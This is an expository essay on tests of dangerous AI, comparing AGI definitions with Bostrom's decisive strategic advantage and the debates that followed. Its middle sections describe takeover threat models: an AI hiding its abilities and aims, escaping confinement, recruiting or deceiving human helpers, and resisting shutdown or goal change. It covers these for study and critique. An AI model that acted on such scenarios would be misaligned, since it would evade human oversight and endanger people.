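# Decisive strategic advantage and the ability to defeat humanity as tests of dangerous AI

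## Two kinds of test: how intelligent an AI is, and whether it could win

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to say which systems worry them. One test is whether an AI matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of mental work. The terms "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" all refer to levels of intelligence in this sense. Another test is whether an AI could win if its goals conflicted with humanity's. The best-known criterion of this second kind is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014. Other writers have since proposed weaker criteria.

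Two imagined systems show how far the approaches can diverge. The first, the office system, does any desk work, from tax returns to legal drafting, as well as a competent person would. It has no goals of its own and stops when it finishes the job it was given. The second, the hacking system, fails school geometry and writes poor essays, but it breaks into computer networks better than any human specialist and is superb at persuading people. It also pursues a goal, such as keeping as many processors as possible busy with a calculation that nobody needs.

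The office system passes a test of general intelligence that the hacking system fails badly, so by that test the office system is the dangerous one. If the test is whether an AI could win a conflict, the hacking system is the one to examine, because the office system has no goal that could lead to conflict. Either verdict could be wrong. Somebody could give the office system a goal, and it would already be skilled at network security and negotiation, since both are office jobs. The hacking system might still lose, because break-ins and persuasion may not be enough against everyone who would try to stop it. The example shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which is better.

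### Thresholds of general intelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good set an early threshold of this type. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He did not offer the definition as a test of danger, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He alluded to the danger in a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*: the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it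 is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His definition does not require docility, so a machine could meet the threshold whether or not it was docile.

Later terms set the bar at the human level, and here the trouble is that people mean different things by the same words. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, separates three senses of "human-level AI" in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021):

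- a single system that is, in some general way, as intelligent as a human being;
- a single system that can do anything a given human can do, where the human in question might be an average one, the best one, or any human at all;
- a level of automation at which machines working without help do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Carlsmith prefers the automation sense, which describes what machines can do collectively. A large collection of specialised programs could therefore satisfy it even if no single program came close to matching a human's range of abilities. Small changes in wording also make a large difference to forecasts. In expert forecasts from 2017 that Carlsmith cites, the median probability that machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was asked.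 For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the medians were 3% and 10%. He puts little weight on the numbers themselves, but the gap between them is a reason to ask for the definition whenever someone gives a date for human-level AI.

"AGI" is an even looser term. Carlsmith finds writers using it to mean human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, one method of building capable systems, and sometimes just "the big AI thing". He also distrusts the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI, because it blurs a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. Morris and colleagues draw a different distinction in their 2023 framework, "Levels of AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it as a distinction between depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, and breadth, meaning generality across tasks.

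*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define the term. By its definition, an AI is an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and as proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of ability tests. The list has ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each part counts for up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. In October 2025, the paper gave OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, 27% and GPT-5 57%, with both at zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are no guide to later models. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be crippled by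 its inability to retain anything.

The score leaves out physical skills and specialised know-how of economic value. It includes planning, meaning devising steps towards a specified goal, but a system earns those marks whether or not it has any goal outside the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the definition excludes autonomous agency but never states whether performance in response to prompts is enough. On the natural reading, the office system could score 100% if it could see and hear. The hacking system could score very little, since none of the ten parts tests the ability to break into networks.

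Hendrycks and colleagues list several "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. A "pandemic AI" can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A "cyberwarfare AI" can carry out complex campaigns against power grids, financial systems or defence networks. A "self-sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. A "recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and so produce markedly better systems. None of these definitions requires an AI to match a well-educated adult in every area. That seems right, and it means that even a precise measure of AGI would not show whether a less general system could already do great harm.

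Superintelligence is a higher standard. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a second definition on 22 October 2025 in its Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the number of signatures at almost 65,000 that same month.

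The Statement's supporting texts set different thresholds for superintelligence. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026, in its current version), describes an AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The preamble, which *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reproduces, uses the wording "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that beat every living person at two thirds of such tasks and did badly at the rest would be a superintelligence by the press release's definition but not by the preamble's. Hardin also quotes one signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, who says superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power that people could neither understand nor control. Fry may be right about the outcome, but his claim needs a separate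 argument because neither definition mentions power or control.

Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because of brain capabilities that those animals lack, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, he argues, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Carlsmith calls arguments of this type suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology must explain a good part of human dominance. People can also shape much of the process by which they build AI, whereas apes did nothing to steer human evolution. These objections don't remove the worry, but they weaken the inference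 from "more intelligent" to "in control", because how strongly intelligence indicates power depends on the case.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, not by a level of intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify how the system works, how general it is or what it is good at. Carlsmith points out that an AI that disempowered humanity would qualify, but the term is of little use to him because the transformation is what he wants to forecast, "the result, not the cause". Definitions by profit have a similar defect. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earned billions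 without being generally intelligent.

### Power, and three questions about a system

Whether an AI could win is a question about power, which Carlsmith defines informally as whatever is useful, in a given environment, to many different agents with many different goals. In the world as it is, money, computing capacity, weapons and allies all count. Other environments have other forms of power. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space, where power meant control of movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to move blocks into place and lock them as barriers. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their own room. The hiders had no direct use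 for the ramp, but controlling it kept the seekers from using it.

Whether an AI is dangerous in this sense depends on whether its abilities would let it prevail against the resistance it met, whether it would try, and whether it would get the chance. Carlsmith divides his discussion of how to prevent unwanted power-seeking the same way, into controlling a system's capabilities, its objectives and its circumstances. People who agree on two of the three questions can still reach opposite conclusions about risk because they disagree on the other.

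A test of whether an AI could win has no fixed pass mark. A calculus exam stays the same no matter who else has studied calculus, but the power a skill gives an AI depends on its surroundings. Carlsmith notes that this power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. The hacking system might overwhelm today's networks but be only a nuisance to networks that equally good defensive programs had repaired. Whether an AI could win is therefore harder to test than how intelligent it is, even if it is closer to what people fear.

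Knowing how intelligent an AI is does little to show whether it would try to defeat humanity, because that depends on its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means here the capacity to find effective means to an end, which is a narrower notion than superiority in nearly every domain. A system could be excellent at finding means and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that strange goals are likely or that people could easily give an AI good ones.

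Still, a system with a strange goal may have ordinary reasons for seeking power. A system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also calculate more if pi remains its goal, so it has a reason to resist having that goal changed. Extra processors would help, as would money to buy them and better technology to build them. A system with a goal involving paperclips or grains of sand would have nearly the same reasons. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, "instrumental" because the system pursues these things as means, and he credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. Power is by definition useful for many different goals, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to want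 more power, provided it can see what would advance that goal.

An AI can have a reason to seek power without trying to get it, and Carlsmith insists that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about AI systems, not a conceptual truth. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This is harmful, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid. Training might produce a system that never considers such plans, or one whose objectives rate them very low. Carlsmith grants both possibilities but considers the first delicate, because the system would have to understand how power could serve its objective and yet consistently ignore this when planning. The hide-and-seek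 result doesn't settle whether training can prevent power-seeking, since nobody was trying to discourage the players from taking the blocks. There is also a philosophical dispute about Bostrom's argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts are adequate.

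An AI's chance to act depends on its setting. The same program might have access to the internet and a company's bank account in one setting and run on an isolated machine in another. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs it received, from one that merely never does so on the inputs it actually receives. The second is enough to avoid a disaster, but he regards it as a warning sign if a project's safety depends on certain situations never arising.

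### Necessary and sufficient criteria

A criterion for dangerous AI can be necessary, meaning that no system is dangerous without meeting it, or sufficient, meaning that every system that meets it is dangerous. For example, a driving licence is necessary for driving legally in most places but not sufficient, since the driver may be drunk. Much confusion comes from mistaking one kind of criterion for the other.

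Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose their definition of AGI as a test of danger, and meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be dangerous. The office system could meet the definition without wanting anything, and the hacking system could be dangerous without meeting it. The ability to dominate the world is much closer to a sufficient condition, at least for whether an AI could win, because a system with the means to dominate the world can win by definition. It is a poor candidate for a necessary condition, because an AI could do terrible damage with far less.

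A criterion meant to be necessary will include many harmless systems, while one meant to be sufficient will miss dangerous systems or identify them late. Which error is worse depends on the use. An inspector deciding which systems to examine can tolerate false alarms, but a prohibition limited to superintelligence, under either of the Statement's wordings, would miss the hacking system. False alarms are a bigger problem for a forecaster, because systems that meet a merely necessary condition may arrive without bringing much danger. Carlsmith knowingly accepts this problem. His argument is built on the category of "advanced, planning, strategically aware" systems, which leans towards the necessary side, and he asks readers to remember, when they assign probabilities, that some of these systems might pose little threat even in aggregate. He had not yet heard of a good capability threshold that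 was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists.

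## 2005 to 2014: Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom described a world under a single power before he wrote about how an AI might gain such power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, borrowing the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

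A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship over the whole planet, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also counts a universally accepted moral code, if it coordinates and enforces behaviour well enough. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant would prefer to avoid, so a singleton could be good. It could also be bad, and there would then be no other states to overtake it, invade it or take in people who leave, as there are when a single state goes bad.

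Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route he mentioned was a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules. An agency with a decisive lead in either could use that technology to stop everyone else from catching up.

### What the definition requires

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could be a company, a state or an AI system.

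A DSA is an ability, while a singleton is one possible result of using it. Either can exist without the other. Governments could create a singleton by treaty even if none of them could conquer the rest, and the holder of a DSA could choose not to use it.

Whether a technology gives its owner a DSA depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Complete domination is a high bar, and later writers proposed lower ones, called "major strategic advantage" and "prepotence". The definition also applies only to contests, so it does not cover people gradually handing their decisions to machines without a fight.

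### Takeoff speed and the lag between rivals

In Bostrom's first analysis, whether one project gets a DSA depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time gap between the leading project and the next. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades.

Bostrom estimated the lag from six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, by looking at how long the second country took to match the first. By his rough count it took 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human being, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the first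 project would therefore almost certainly finish before any other had begun. In a slow one, several projects would probably be under way at once, and perhaps none would ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

Two projects can differ greatly in capability even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project starting six months before its rival. A project takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12 and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15, so the leader has three months to disable it.

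A simple model assumes that capability, measured on some index, doubles every d weeks for both projects and that the rival follows the leader's path L weeks late. The leader has then doubled its capability L/d times since it was at the rival's current level, so the ratio between them is 2^(L/d). Bostrom's four-month lag for satellites is about 17 weeks, and the table shows the ratio for that lag at different rates of growth.

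| Doubling time | Doublings in 17 weeks | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 4.25 | about 19 |
| 2 weeks | 8.5 | about 360 |
| 1 week | 17 | about 131,000 |

A thousandfold lead requires about ten doublings. The rival would have to be ten weeks behind at one doubling a week, and more than three years behind at one doubling every 17 weeks.

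Bostrom expected the doublings to speed up. In his model, the rate at which a system improves equals the "optimization power" applied to it, roughly the amount of skilled design effort, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In one illustration, recalcitrance equals 1/I, where I is the system's capability. People contribute a constant effort c, and from the crossover onwards the system adds effort equal to its own capability, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. If human effort alone had been doubling capability every 18 months, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months.

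If a rival follows this curve three months late, the leader is only 12% ahead when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold from there, the rival has grown about eightfold, and the ratio between them is more than 100 to 1. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration and notes that physical limits would stop it, but it shows how a modest lead could become enormous while the rival stays just three months behind.

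However, the ratio between two scores on a capability index does not measure relative power. The scale is chosen by whoever builds the index, and twice the score might mean twice as many lines of working code, which would not give the leader twice as many factories or allies. In some contests, extra capability stops helping beyond a certain point. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat another perfect player, even with 131,000 times the computing power. In other contests a small edge is decisive, as when one army can read the other's messages. Inferring a DSA from a capability ratio therefore requires an account of what the extra capability would let the leader do and how its opponents could respond.

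The lag may not stay fixed either. Rivals can copy published ideas or steal secret ones, which helps whoever is behind. Bostrom compares this to cycling, where a rider can shelter from the wind behind another only by staying close. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is copying. He adds that an AI might keep secrets better than a company can, because its parts, unlike employees, need not have interests of their own that might lead them to sell its plans. Governments could also nationalise a promising project at home or sabotage one abroad.

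### Why an AI might use an advantage that states let pass

Bostrom's closest historical case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He says it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

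The United States tried a gentler course with the Baruch Plan of 1946, offering to give up its monopoly and place uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

It is doubtful that the American advantage was decisive. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, one commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities to atomic bombs might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. This is a serious objection if the monopoly is meant as an example of a DSA, but less serious if it is only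 meant to show a state declining to press an advantage. It also shows that the criterion is hard to apply, because nobody can be sure an advantage is decisive until somebody tries to use it.

Bostrom lists several things that restrain human beings in such a position and asks whether they would restrain a superintelligent AI:

- People and states get less and less benefit from additional resources. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally might take more gambles of that kind.
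- People often settle for a good enough result, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. An AI might simply maximise.
- Revolutions seldom turn out as their leaders promised, and uncertainty of this kind discourages irreversible steps. A superintelligence might be able to foresee the consequences better.
- Conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could later do the same to the remaining 25. An AI that is a single unified agent has no such problem.
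- World conquest by nuclear war would have had an almost unthinkable cost. A much larger technological lead might let its owner disarm every other country without killing anyone.

Most of these points show only that a restraint *need not* apply to an AI. Developers might build a system that settles for good enough results, or one with firm prohibitions, and Bostrom's list includes no estimate of how likely they are to fail. The point about the losses involved in a takeover also applies to humans with a DSA. A government that could disarm its rivals without losses would be far more tempted to do so than the American government was in 1946. The list therefore gives a reason not to treat the restraint of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent, but it doesn't establish that an AI with a DSA would use its advantage.

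### Six tasks and their "superpowers"

Chapter 6 is about how an AI that starts out as just software could take control of the world. Bostrom does not think an intelligence score would help answer this. He writes that even if we knew a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would not know what it could do, since it might be good only at intelligence tests. He instead lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower.

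| Superpower | What it would let an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, persuade its keepers to release it, influence governments |
| Hacking | Take over computers, escape confinement, steal money, hijack infrastructure or military robots |
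| Technology research | Create military forces, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

The standard for each superpower is relative. To have the hacking superpower, a system must be much better than the people and programs that defend computers, so the hacking system imagined earlier would lose its superpower if the world's defences caught up. Bostrom sets a higher standard for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He concludes that only one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

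Intelligence amplification is special because an AI that has it can develop the other superpowers on the list. An AI that is very bad at persuasion but better at AI research than everyone else combined could design a version of itself that persuades well. Bostrom says such skills are within the system's "indirect reach". An AI might also start from a different superpower. For example, one with the strategizing superpower could arrange for human programmers to concentrate on improving it.

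Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have one superpower for long without gaining the others. He can imagine an engineering AI that designs molecular machines but lacks skills in other areas. But such a system might need a broad range of abilities to understand what its users wanted, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. It is also unclear how quickly skill at AI research would turn into skill at everything else. An AI can test new code within seconds, but it would have to test a new way of influencing governments on real governments, and failed attempts might expose it.

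### From seed AI to takeover

Bostrom arranges the superpowers into a scenario with four phases.

1. **Pre-criticality.** Scientists build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. At first the programmers do most of the work, and the AI's share grows as it becomes more capable.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. This sets off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had expected. It acquires the intelligence amplification superpower and uses that to develop the other five.
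3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and may hide both its abilities and its aims. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or finds a flaw that lets it escape. It then gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
4. **Overt implementation.** Once the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy, it pursues its goal directly. It might begin with a strike that eliminates humanity, using a weapon it had developed and deployed in secret. If it were sure that people could not interfere, it might not target them at all, and they could die because its construction projects destroyed their habitat.

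For the third phase, Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI designs proteins that assemble into a primitive molecular machine, which can then build better ones. It orders the corresponding DNA from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix the vials by paying or deceiving them. The design work requires superhuman skill, but an AI could find a gullible person on the internet without it. Bostrom uses the example to argue that an AI without a body could still be dangerous, because one human accomplice would probably be enough. He also warns readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any that people can think of.

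That warning is reasonable, but it makes the scenario hard to test. If a critic shows that one plan would fail, a defender can reply that the AI would choose another. It is more useful to ask whether opponents would have time to respond. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, the guide to this chapter, one participant worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets permanently before it let one trader become so dominant. People can change the rules when they are losing, but only if they notice in time, which is why Bostrom's AI hides during the third phase.

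Bostrom treats superintelligence as a means to a DSA. He says that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a DSA. If ten rivals finished a slow takeoff together, perhaps none of them would have one, even though each had a superintelligence. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together far surpass the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anyone a DSA, because different people would control them and they would not act as a unit. (Holden Karnofsky later argued that even human-level AIs could defeat humanity if enough of them acted together.) A state might also gain a DSA through some other technology, without superintelligence. The danger in Bostrom's story comes from an AI that is able to prevail and has goals that conflict with humanity's. A superintelligence with equally strong opponents would be a different and possibly smaller problem.

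### Davis's elephant and the reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made one of the earliest detailed attacks on the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom argues from humanity's dominance over other animals, which he attributes to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) answers that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect on power, so the small increase cannot show that more intelligence reliably brings more power. Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence might be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them.

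Davis is equally unimpressed by speed, arguing that a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can do if it has ten times as long. He also objects that Bostrom's superintelligence seems to outsmart eight billion people acting together merely because it is superintelligent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a reply to Davis. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* contends that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people. MIRI also argues that the gap between AI and people could be far larger than any between elephants and mice. Transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A group of AI scientists who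 thought a million times faster than human scientists would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Saving time would matter in a conflict, because a slower opponent would not have the extra time it needed.

MIRI's reply deals well with the point about speed, although its figures describe how fast an AI could think, not how fast it could get results. MIRI concedes that if a discovery depended on first building a huge particle accelerator, construction might slow the AI more than its own thinking did, and would be easier for people to monitor. The elephant comparison is harder to dismiss, because if MIRI says that the gap between AI and humans need not resemble a gap between two mammals, that rules out the mouse comparison too. Neither comparison shows how much power a given amount of intelligence would bring.

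A comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests a better reading of the history. Bostrom says that intelligence made humans powerful by letting them pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge accumulated over generations. The commenter questions whether general intelligence was responsible, since the improvement could have been specific to storing and communicating information. On this view, an AI might be powerful because it could share everything it learned with all its copies, regardless of its score on a general test. That would explain Davis's evidence, since larger brains would have done little for animals that could not accumulate knowledge. It would also support Bostrom's decision to look at particular strategic abilities.

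Davis still considered the risk small in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*. He put the probability that autonomous AI would become one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years below one in a hundred. But his objection concerns how likely a superintelligence is to gain a DSA. He agrees that general AI is potentially dangerous, and even if his elephant argument is right, it does not imply that an AI that gained a DSA would be safe.

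### Whether a slow takeoff leaves room for a winner

Bostrom's case is strongest if takeoff is fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubts it will be fast, argued in a section of Grace's guide that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group that keeps one to itself will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

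A commenter objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world, because it might need to overcome only certain armies or could steal what others had made. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a very productive firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to rob everyone else and get away with it.

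The most detailed answer came five years later, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Kokotajlo grants Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still sees at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, will be able to gain a DSA.

He begins with the claim that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He expresses the gaps in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would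 be enough in a world that changes 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months would be enough in one that changes 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo then argues that one project could get that far ahead by hoarding its discoveries, even without innovating faster than everybody else combined. Suppose a leading project makes 12 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while nine others make 10 each and publish them. After a year the leader can use 102 discoveries and each of the others only 90, although the leader made fewer than an eighth of the total. The gap grows every year. Leaks and spies would narrow it, but Kokotajlo does not expect them to become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research does. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb.

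Kokotajlo's historical comparison is shaky because it transports an entire country back in time, with its factories, trained crews and finished ships. An AI project 30 years ahead in ideas would still have to build things in the present. He also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years. Six months therefore corresponds to the 30 years he relies on only if change is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

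A project that hoards its discoveries also gives up the income from selling them. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies already survive for years without making a profit. But in an economy growing as fast as he imagines, rivals that sold their technology could soon have much more to spend on research. A company might keep both the income and the secrecy by selling access to a system without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do.

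He also considers whether the other projects could unite and keep their discoveries from the leader. In the example above, nine projects that shared only among themselves would have 90 discoveries a year against the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to one another. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain a DSA. This is consistent with the definition, but he thereby concedes much of what his opponents wanted to say, because world domination by a broad alliance is very different from domination by one laboratory or one machine.

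*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that there may be no single decisive step in capability, whatever the pace of change. An AI might first improve a country's cyberattacks, then its intelligence analysis and later its weapons design. If rivals can find a partial answer to each improvement before the next arrives, the leader may stay ahead for decades without ever being able to attack safely. Kokotajlo's naval example suggests that small steps could still add up, since a navy that falls enough steps behind is helpless. The disagreement is therefore about how many steps the leader can take before its rivals catch up, and how quickly defenders can respond to each one. The history of warships is weak evidence about how either would go with AI.

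### When the holder is a state

Much of the later discussion imagines a government holding the decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The usual argument is that the United States must build powerful AI before China does, because whoever builds it first will determine the future. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls the premise of this argument the "theoretical DSA-AI thesis": it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a DSA.

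Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended a version of the premise in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and it presents the race as one for the free world's survival. However, a decisive military advantage is not necessarily a DSA in Bostrom's sense, because one country can be certain to defeat another on the battlefield and still be unable to dominate it.

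Nuclear retaliation is the clearest reason why a lead in AI currently gives a state much less than world domination. A country that was hopelessly outmatched in every other respect could still destroy its enemy's cities. To dominate it, an attacker would have to disable nearly all its weapons at once, shoot them down after launch, or prevent its leaders from using them. If the defender had 1,000 warheads and the attacker destroyed 99% of them, ten would remain. Advanced AI might eventually change this, for example by finding every submarine and mobile launcher. The same threat might not deter an AI acting for itself. An AI that placed no value on cities would be deterred only to the extent that retaliation endangered the data centres, power stations and people it still needed.

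Sabotage could prevent a project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would disrupt a rival's bid for dominance through AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres, and that the expectation of this could deter everyone from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Bostrom had noted in 2014 that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. Sabotage only works if rivals know about the project and have time to act. A takeoff of several years would give them many chances, but one that took two weeks might be over before they had agreed on what was happening.

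Because so much depends on such details, it helps to examine one route to a DSA at a time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions for doing so. One is what materials the route requires. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Another is how long somebody would have to control a superintelligence to gain a DSA. If a few hours were enough, a rogue employee could gain it instead of the government that had paid for the system, but if it took months, even a military coup might fail.

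Such questions assume that the system does what its controller wants. Bostrom worried more that a superintelligence might act against the project that created it as well as against the rest of the world. A state could then win the race to build one, but the system would hold the decisive advantage instead of the state.

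## 2016 to 2020: criteria weaker than world domination

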